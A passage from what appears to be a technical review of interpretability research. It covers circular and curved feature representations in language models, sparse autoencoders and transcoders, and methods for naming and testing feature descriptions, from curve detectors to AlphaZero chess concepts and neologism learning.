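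Expectations for autoencoders have fallen, however. In an update that János Kramár co-wrote, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it can measure progress. Barez and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring what a network represents, but suggest probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known. They also advise treating a dictionary as one of several approximate decompositions, not as the list of true features.

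Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input through sparse latents, so they describe a computation and not just its result. Cross-layer transcoders let each latent contribute to the outputs of several later layers. When researchers used one to replace every non-linear layer except attention in an 18-layer language model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

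Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts, few of which matter for any one input. Researchers tested it on a language model with 67 million parameters, varying the number of available parts from half to four times the original. The number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. The method is a promising answer to the problem of dictionary size, but the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changed the output drastically. Nobody has yet shown that it works on much larger models.

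In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look only at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. To compute "x₃ and x₆", for example, a layer can give both inputs positive weights into the same few units, each of which computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). A unit may belong to several such groups, so it is hard to interpret by itself, but the shared pattern of signs identifies the pair. Adler and colleagues found such patterns in small trained networks and could read some of the computed formulas directly from the weights. Most of these networks had a single hidden layer and learned Boolean formulas, and the method for deeper networks is still preliminary.

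## Features laid out as circles and curves

Sparse autoencoders and most probes model a feature as a single direction, with larger values further along it. Days of the week don't fit this layout well. If Monday to Sunday are the points 1 to 7 on a line, Sunday and Monday are farthest apart despite being consecutive. A weighted sum can also only rise or fall along a line, so it can't be highest at Wednesday. On a circle, neighbouring days are always close, and for every day some weighted sum of the two coordinates is highest at that day. The circle is an example of a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which one feature's value varies.

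### When a feature needs more than one dimension

A two-dimensional feature might be only two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent.
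- The feature is a mixture, meaning that b is zero on a separate share of the inputs, where only a varies.

Latitude and longitude could meet the first condition. Dog breeds would meet the second if each breed had its own direction. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Their coordinates cos θ and sin θ are not independent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and 1 or −1 when the cosine is 0. Rotating the coordinates does not remove this dependence, because the circle stays the same, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Engels and colleagues note that such a feature is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Linear probes can recover cos θ and sin θ, but not θ itself.

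Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 for irreducible features, which are multi-dimensional features that can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined what each group could reconstruct. Real activations rarely split exactly in either way, so they scored how close each group came. Among 1,000 groups, those for the weekdays (ranked 9th), the years of the 20th century (15th) and the months (28th) formed circles. The researchers found few other such features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

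### Addition on a circle

Circles are useful for modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. To compute this on a circle, place each number n at the angle n × 360°/7, so that one step is about 51.4°:

1. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434.
2. By the addition formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, the cosine of the sum is 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.223. By the matching formula sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, its sine is 0.975.
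3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, where C is the angle of c. This equals cos(A + B − C), so it is highest when c is the right answer.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

If the network has one input unit per number, the cosines and sines in step 1 are weighted sums of the raw input. The scores in step 3 are weighted sums of the two results from step 2, so only the products in step 2 are non-linear.

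Small networks learn this method without anyone designing it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon fitted those pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to approach 100% accuracy on the others. This late generalisation is called grokking.

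The network used five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart rather than adjacent. On any single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and the second-best 0.998. The network adds the scores from several circles, which peak together only at the right answer. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. As with sparse parity, the network made gradual progress before its test accuracy rose.

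A model can learn modular arithmetic without being a neural network or using gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that reweights its inputs by the average gradient outer product, on arithmetic modulo 61. It fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100%.

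Meanwhile, the blocks of the method's feature matrix that link the two numbers had become circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The entries in such a block depend only on the numbers' positions relative to one another. An ordinary kernel method learned the task easily when the researchers gave it random circulant features. They also proved that kernel machines with such features can carry out the same Fourier method. This kind of feature learning differs from finding a few relevant inputs, because every input matters here.

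### Weekdays and months in language models

Some large language models trained on general text can do modular addition, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8, although it also represents months and weekdays as circles, so having a circular representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

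To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day, such as Monday, to another day's position on the circle. They set the rest of the activation to its average so that information about the original day stored there could not interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

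*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months differently from the small transformer, which uses rotation. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22–25. They then transferred activations between different kinds of question. The sum from "6+8=" tended to make the model answer "February" to a question about months, and the sum from "six months after August" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an arithmetic question. For "twenty months after October", they often recovered the correct sum of 30, even though the model had given the wrong month.

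The model does use circles for the addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers and include 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a position. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

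At least for this model, the interventions by Engels and colleagues therefore support only the conclusion that the month circle affects which month the model starts from. The model doesn't add by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, and they did not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

### A ring or seven separate states

If the weekdays lie on a continuous ring, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next, as though the ring represented time.

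*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation along the curve changed the model's most likely answer smoothly from one day to the next, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours and sometimes go to unrelated words. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's outputs better than straight-line distances did. The correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line for weekdays, and 0.89 and 0.53 for months.

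Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disputed the continuous reading in a later reply, *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 and measured how strongly a small change there affected layer 28. The effect had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday, so moving steadily along the curve changed the output little near a day and rapidly between days. The earlier experiment may have looked smooth because layer 28 is close to the output, where changes in the activation translate almost directly into changes in the answer.

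The gaps between days did not seem to represent time either. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day mostly outside the plane of the ring.

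When the text was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring, not along the arc between the two days. This differs from the belief-state fractal, where intermediate points represent intermediate probabilities. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

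The time-of-day experiment is the most convincing part of the reply because it tests a specific meaning that the gaps could have and finds that a different direction represents it. The sensitivity minima are weaker evidence, because low sensitivity may not reliably identify naturally occurring activations and the model's scores for the seven weekday tokens contributed to the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

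### Counting characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although it receives tokens and not their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not.

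A linear probe on an early layer predicts the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 nevertheless lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Replacing only the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions increased the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break.

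The model also represents the width of earlier lines on a curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. An attention head compares this width with the current character count. How much information the head copies from an earlier token depends on the dot product of a vector from the current token and one from the earlier token. Suppose that count i and width k are at angles iθ and kθ on the same circle, and the head rotates the counts forward by 5θ. The dot product is then cos((i + 5 − k)θ), which is highest when exactly five characters remain. If each number were represented along a single dimension, the product would grow with i and k and could not single out a particular difference.

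Heads in Claude do something similar on the more complicated curves. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but others use different offsets, so the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases.

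The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to separate words that fit from words that don't.

### Why the curve ripples

If 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are only 0.042 apart, and a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for another. Adding two circles in separate dimensions, one that the counts go around twice and one that they go around three times, increases this distance to 0.09, even after every activation is rescaled to length 1. Projected into three dimensions, the added circles look like ripples on the original one.

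As a side effect, the ripples make the cosine similarity between two values alternately fall and rise as the gap between them grows. In this example, it falls to −0.44 at a gap of 31 counts, rises to about 0.02 at 53, and falls again to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound between Claude's count vectors and call it ringing. They argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the values distinguishable. In a simulation, points on a six-dimensional sphere that attracted their near neighbours and repelled all others also settled into such a curve.

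If the values were spread along a single line instead, the highest counts would need very long activations, or neighbouring counts would be very close together. The rippled curve avoids both problems, but one attention head could not easily build it. In the first layer, each counting head contributes a nearly straight piece, and the curve appears only when these pieces are added together.

### Shapes from language statistics

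Networks that never have to add months still arrange them in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this by how often words occur near each other. They study word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a vector based only on these frequencies. The starting point is a matrix with entries of approximately

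log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of words i and j occurring near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. For months, the entry depends mainly on how far apart two months are. January and February occur together about as much more often than chance as November and December do. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, just like the circulant features for modular addition.

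The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose each season has the value 3 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Word embeddings learn the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales. One of these eigenvectors gives every season the same value, so it doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 2. Using these two as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

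With more words, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue and produces the circle, while faster ones add ripples. If the matrix entries fall exponentially with separation, and the whole cycle has length 2, the amplitude of the nth wave is approximately

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly the entries fall. For σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Sequences that don't repeat, such as historical years, form open curves instead. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in language models.

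They also removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia data, as if no sentence mentioned two of them. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the test left out May, which is also a common verb). Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

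The theory also explains this robustness. Thousands of words vary with the season, and their combined effect on the largest eigenvectors grows with their number. Removing the pairs of months changes only 144 entries, too few to alter these eigenvectors much.

Other symmetries lead to other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to musical chords and objects in the night sky. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if both move up or down by the same interval, or if both are inverted. The theory predicts two interlocking circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the learned vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For celestial objects, the similarity was 0.55, based on just four astronomy books.

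Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings. Language models also use context, for example to tell the month of May from the verb. But the statistical explanation fits both GPT-2, which has month circles but can't add months, and Llama, which adds months without using its month circle. A circle can form because of how people write about months, whether or not the model uses it to calculate.

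### What sparse autoencoders recover of a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the points on a curve without making the curve apparent in its individual latents. Although a circle has only two dimensions, training favours many latents that each cover one stretch of it, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent reconstructs a point than when two do so jointly.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch and few are active together. In dilution, many latents overlap without forming a compact group. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. For each curve, adding latents kept improving reconstruction well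 beyond the number that the curve's dimensions would require.

For historical years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Neither kind alone would suggest that the years form a curve. Latents captured the character counts in Claude better. Ten latents with overlapping ranges closely reconstructed the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Even there, Gurnee and colleagues needed the geometric view to see how the attention heads compared counts with line widths.

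Fragmentation may also explain other problems with autoencoders. Many ways of dividing a curve are about equally good, so retraining can produce different latents for the same feature. Changing a single latent can also move the activation off the curve instead of along it.

Researchers can try to regroup the latents that each represent part of the same feature. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. On weekdays, colours and temperatures, this separated the latents for the three features much better than comparing directions did, though the test used only three latents per feature. Without labels, the method also found a curve that nobody had specified in advance, for the degree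 of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one feature.

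## Naming a feature and testing the name

Researchers usually give a short name, such as "curve detector" or "weekdays", to a unit, direction or curve they find in a network's activations. A feature description can cover which inputs activate the feature, how strongly they activate it, and how the feature affects the network's output. Many names are based only on evidence about which inputs activate the feature, and only on the inputs that activate it most. In these cases, researchers also assume that the direction is a feature, although theory often leaves individual directions undetermined.

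### Curve detectors

Some of the most thoroughly tested names belong to ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. According to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, these units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, an article that Nick Cammarata co-wrote, splits the name into separate claims:

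- **Causality:** the units respond to curves, not to something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** they have no second, unrelated function.
- **Family:** together they cover every orientation.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, so the claim that curves caused the activation needed testing. Cammarata and co-authors traced the activation back to the previous layer and found that it came from the curves in the photographs. Images synthesised to activate the unit also contained curves, even when the search favoured varied images.

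To test whether the unit responds only to curves, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images from all activation levels by hand, without seeing the unit's activations. His labels separated fairly cleanly by activation. Some images that activated the unit but that he had labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves he had missed. However, strong activations are very rare. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contribute to the unit's average activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but leaves some room for a second function.

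Drawings of curves let researchers vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the name "curve detector" only roughly predicts how strongly the unit will respond.

Two further tests used the network's weights. Olah and colleagues found that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a separate network by hand, following their account of how the units work. Its curve units responded much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

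### Automatic descriptions

A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many to name by hand. Automatic naming began in vision. In 2017, David Bau and co-authors compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions that people had labelled, and gave the unit the label that matched best. Names could therefore only come from a fixed list. Later systems wrote free text. In 2023, Steven Bills and co-authors at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe units in GPT-2 XL and then predict the units' activations from the descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 of these units and found an average correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and true activations.

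Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a current version of this method:

1. **Sampling.** They group documents by how strongly each one activates the feature, with a separate group for inactive documents. They take 10 documents from across the groups, crop each to a short snippet around its most active token, and mark every token above 10% of the feature's maximum activation.
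2. **Describing.** A language model sees the grouped snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words.
3. **Predicting.** The model receives the description and 50 documents, and predicts which group each document came from.
4. **Scoring.** The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups.

Because the samples include weak activations, the score reflects how strongly inputs activate the feature as well as which ones do. Dugan and colleagues kept only features that scored above 0.7 and built a detector of AI-written text from them. On a test set unlike the training data, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.2 with or without this filter. An ordinary fine-tuned network scored 75.2. With standard autoencoders that had not been adapted to the task, the filter lowered F1 from 88.9 to 80.9, evidently because some useful features had poor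 descriptions.

### A name that is too broad

Suppose a feature is active only on the 50 snippets, out of 1,000, that contain "Monday", and a language model names it "days of the week". That name fits 350 snippets, 50 for each day. It fits every active snippet, so its recall is 100%. But the feature is active on only 50 of the 350 snippets that the name fits, so its precision is 14%. Checking only the top examples would miss this error, because they all contain the name of a day.

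The table compares this name with a correct one and with one that is too narrow. Balanced accuracy, a common score, averages the share of active snippets that the name fits and the share of inactive snippets that it doesn't.

| Name | Snippets it fits | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday names | 350 | 100% | 14% | 84% |
| Monday | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Monday, in sports reports | 10 | 20% | 100% | 60% |

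The broad name still scores 84% because it correctly excludes 650 of the 950 inactive snippets. It could score higher in practice, since evaluators often draw the inactive snippets at random from ordinary text. If only 1% of those snippets mentioned another day, a sample of 25 would have a 78% chance of containing none, and in that case the broad name would score 100%.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of test. In detection, a model judges whether the description fits snippets already known to activate the feature or not, which penalises names that are too narrow. In generation, a model writes new snippets from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature. This penalises names that are too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to Monday but is named "days of the week", and the model mentions each day equally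 often, only one in seven of its snippets will activate the feature.

Neither test measures the feature's effect on the output. To test that, Boggust and colleagues amplify or remove the feature while the network continues a random text, and another model judges whether the description matches the resulting change in the text. Chen cites a 2023 study by Jing Huang and co-authors showing that a description can predict a unit's activations well and still fail to capture what the unit does in the network.

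### Structured descriptions

Restricting the language in which a model writes names can make them more exact. Boggust and colleagues designed a notation with three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches a category of meaning. With "color", for instance, the symbol matches only "color", the lexeme also matches "colors" and "coloring", and the field matches "red" and "blue". Elements can be put in sequence, given as alternatives, made optional, or limited to a context such as politics, where "green" might refer to a party. In the example above, the model would have to choose between the symbol "Monday" and the field "weekday", whereas ordinary prose can leave unclear which is meant.

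The researchers tested these "semantic regexes" on 100 features per layer in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. These descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but generation was the only measure on which statistical tests confirmed this for all three sets of features. The structured descriptions were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common methods that produce prose. This is a good result for a notation that the describing model knew only from a brief definition and a few examples. However, a model that sees only top examples can still choose too broad a category, even when the format is precise.

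### Descriptions from steering

Researchers can add a feature to a network and observe what changes, instead of looking for what activates it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues did this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), using models that combine an image encoder and a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one latent's direction to its activations at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the image.

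A description's score is how often an image generated from it activated the latent more than a random photograph did, so chance is 0.5. The middle column uses the five photographs that most activated the latent, with heat maps showing where it was active. The last column adds steering to those photographs.

| Model | Steering alone | Top images alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
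| InternVL3 | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, but it corrected the top-image method's error of describing a background as an animal. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents in each model on which the two methods differed most. With heat maps, the top-image method made this error in 125 cases. For example, it described one latent as a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering described it as thin, tangled branches with berries. Masking the inactive parts of the photographs reduced these errors to 23 for Gemma and 19 for InternVL3. These latents were the most extreme disagreements, so such errors are presumably less common among latents in general.

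The steered description also depends on how well the language model can put an unfamiliar activation into words. Ferrando and colleagues tried language models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and scores rose steadily with size.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

A test of a feature's name is most informative when it is designed to prove the name wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates such tests with an agent. For each proposed description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the network, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it in response to the failures. A prompt about Tuesday, for example, would expose the error in the name "weekday names".

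The original description of one latent mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the latent responded to informal French in such texts, and all four revised descriptions included this. For another latent, descriptions involving computer code and medical research did about equally well, so the agent reported that the latent probably had several meanings.

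The overall results are less convincing than the examples. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions, and with four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The ranking also used the same seven measures that the agent used to make its revisions, so it is not an independent test.

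### Scores that ignore the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the scorer needs the description to score well. Chen examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model receives a snippet with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website for features.

The number of marks revealed which snippets were active. In active snippets, the software marked the tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation, 1.9 tokens on average. In inactive snippets, it marked tokens at random, but it chose how many to mark by counting all active tokens in the active snippets, including weak ones, so inactive snippets had 3.6 marks on average. In one set of 25 snippets, every active snippet had one mark and every inactive one had two.

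Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" whenever a snippet has the number of marks used for inactive snippets. Across 1,001 test runs on 500 GPT-2 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the description or the text, while language models given both had an average of 0.838. Chen supplied the number of marks to look for, but a version that estimated it from the marks themselves still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. That version's advantage was uncertain on a small sample from Gemma.

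A token's position in a snippet can also reveal where the activation is. In the same data, 91% of active snippets had their most active token exactly in the middle. A rule that predicts activity only at the middle token of every snippet had a correlation of about 0.72 with the true activations, while Llama-3.1-8B, using the descriptions, reached 0.39.

A shortcut can exist without language models using it. When Chen gave active and inactive snippets the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcuts had changed which features ranked highest. The finding mainly affects what a score means in absolute terms. An accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that ignores the description can beat it and a name as wrong as "weekday names" can match it.

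Descriptions carry information about their features. Chen cut new snippets at random positions, which removed the clue from the middle token, and used a commercial model called Jev to predict activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among features. Chen recommends that researchers report each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

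Earlier checks varied the network or the method instead of the test data. Chen cites work by Thomas Heap and co-authors in which autoencoders for transformers with random weights scored close to those for trained transformers. This can happen because word identity can be decoded even from untrained networks, so a description of a direction that detects "Monday" can be accurate there too. The score measures whether the description fits the direction, not whether training produced that direction or the network uses it. In another study, by van der Ben and co-authors, the settings of the scoring procedure affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

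### Chess concepts without names

All these methods assume that a suitable description exists. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a small area and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had expected such a feature, although it helps detect the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. It had no existing name, but "high-low frequency detector" describes it well, and the tests for curve detectors also work for it.

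AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, may have features that are harder to describe. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such features and tried to teach them to people. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen sequence of moves with inferior ones that it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest vector v such that

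v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the chosen sequence and z⁻ the activation in an inferior one. The vector thus stands for something that the better plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

Two filters removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and tested it on others. This version had originally agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of such positions. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
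- **Novelty.** They checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

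| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The improvement is substantial for players of this strength, but it doesn't prove that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They had controlled for general learning in the student networks by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

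One of AlphaZero's concepts shows how hard naming can be. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's king, which later makes it worth giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. In another, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of AlphaZero's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but say this may not capture it fully. By the standards of the Monday example, the description is probably far too broad, since it would fit many positions unrelated to this vector. Yet the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

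### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for the concepts that networks learn. A familiar name encourages people to assume that a network's concept is the same as theirs. If researchers call a unit that correlates with sentiment a "sentiment neuron", they may overlook cases where it differs from human judgements. A new word would remind them that they still have to discover what it means, and they could use it in ordinary sentences.

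Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of adding words to a language model, Gemma-3-4B. They added a new token and trained only its input vector, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. The training examples were prompts that used the token to ask for a certain kind of answer, each followed by a response of that kind. The responses for one word were all a single sentence long, while those for other words were flattering or deliberately wrong.

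The researchers measured how far each word moved the model's answers from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. They then asked the model what the word meant and put its reply into the prompt in place of the word. A good description should have the same effect as the word. The table shows how much of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples each version of the prompt closed, for four of the seven concepts and on average for all seven. Values above 100% mean the answers went further than the examples.

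| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model had never seen a description of the new words, so its accurate replies are surprising. Its replies were not always reliable, as the result for "like" shows.

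When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack", which would mean nothing to most people as a description of an answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore have the right effect on a network without making sense to people, so their understanding of it has to be tested separately.

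These experiments mostly taught the model concepts that people already had, such as brevity. They show that people can use a new word to control a model, but not yet that the word can help them understand an unfamiliar concept, such as one from AlphaZero.

### Whether human terms are enough

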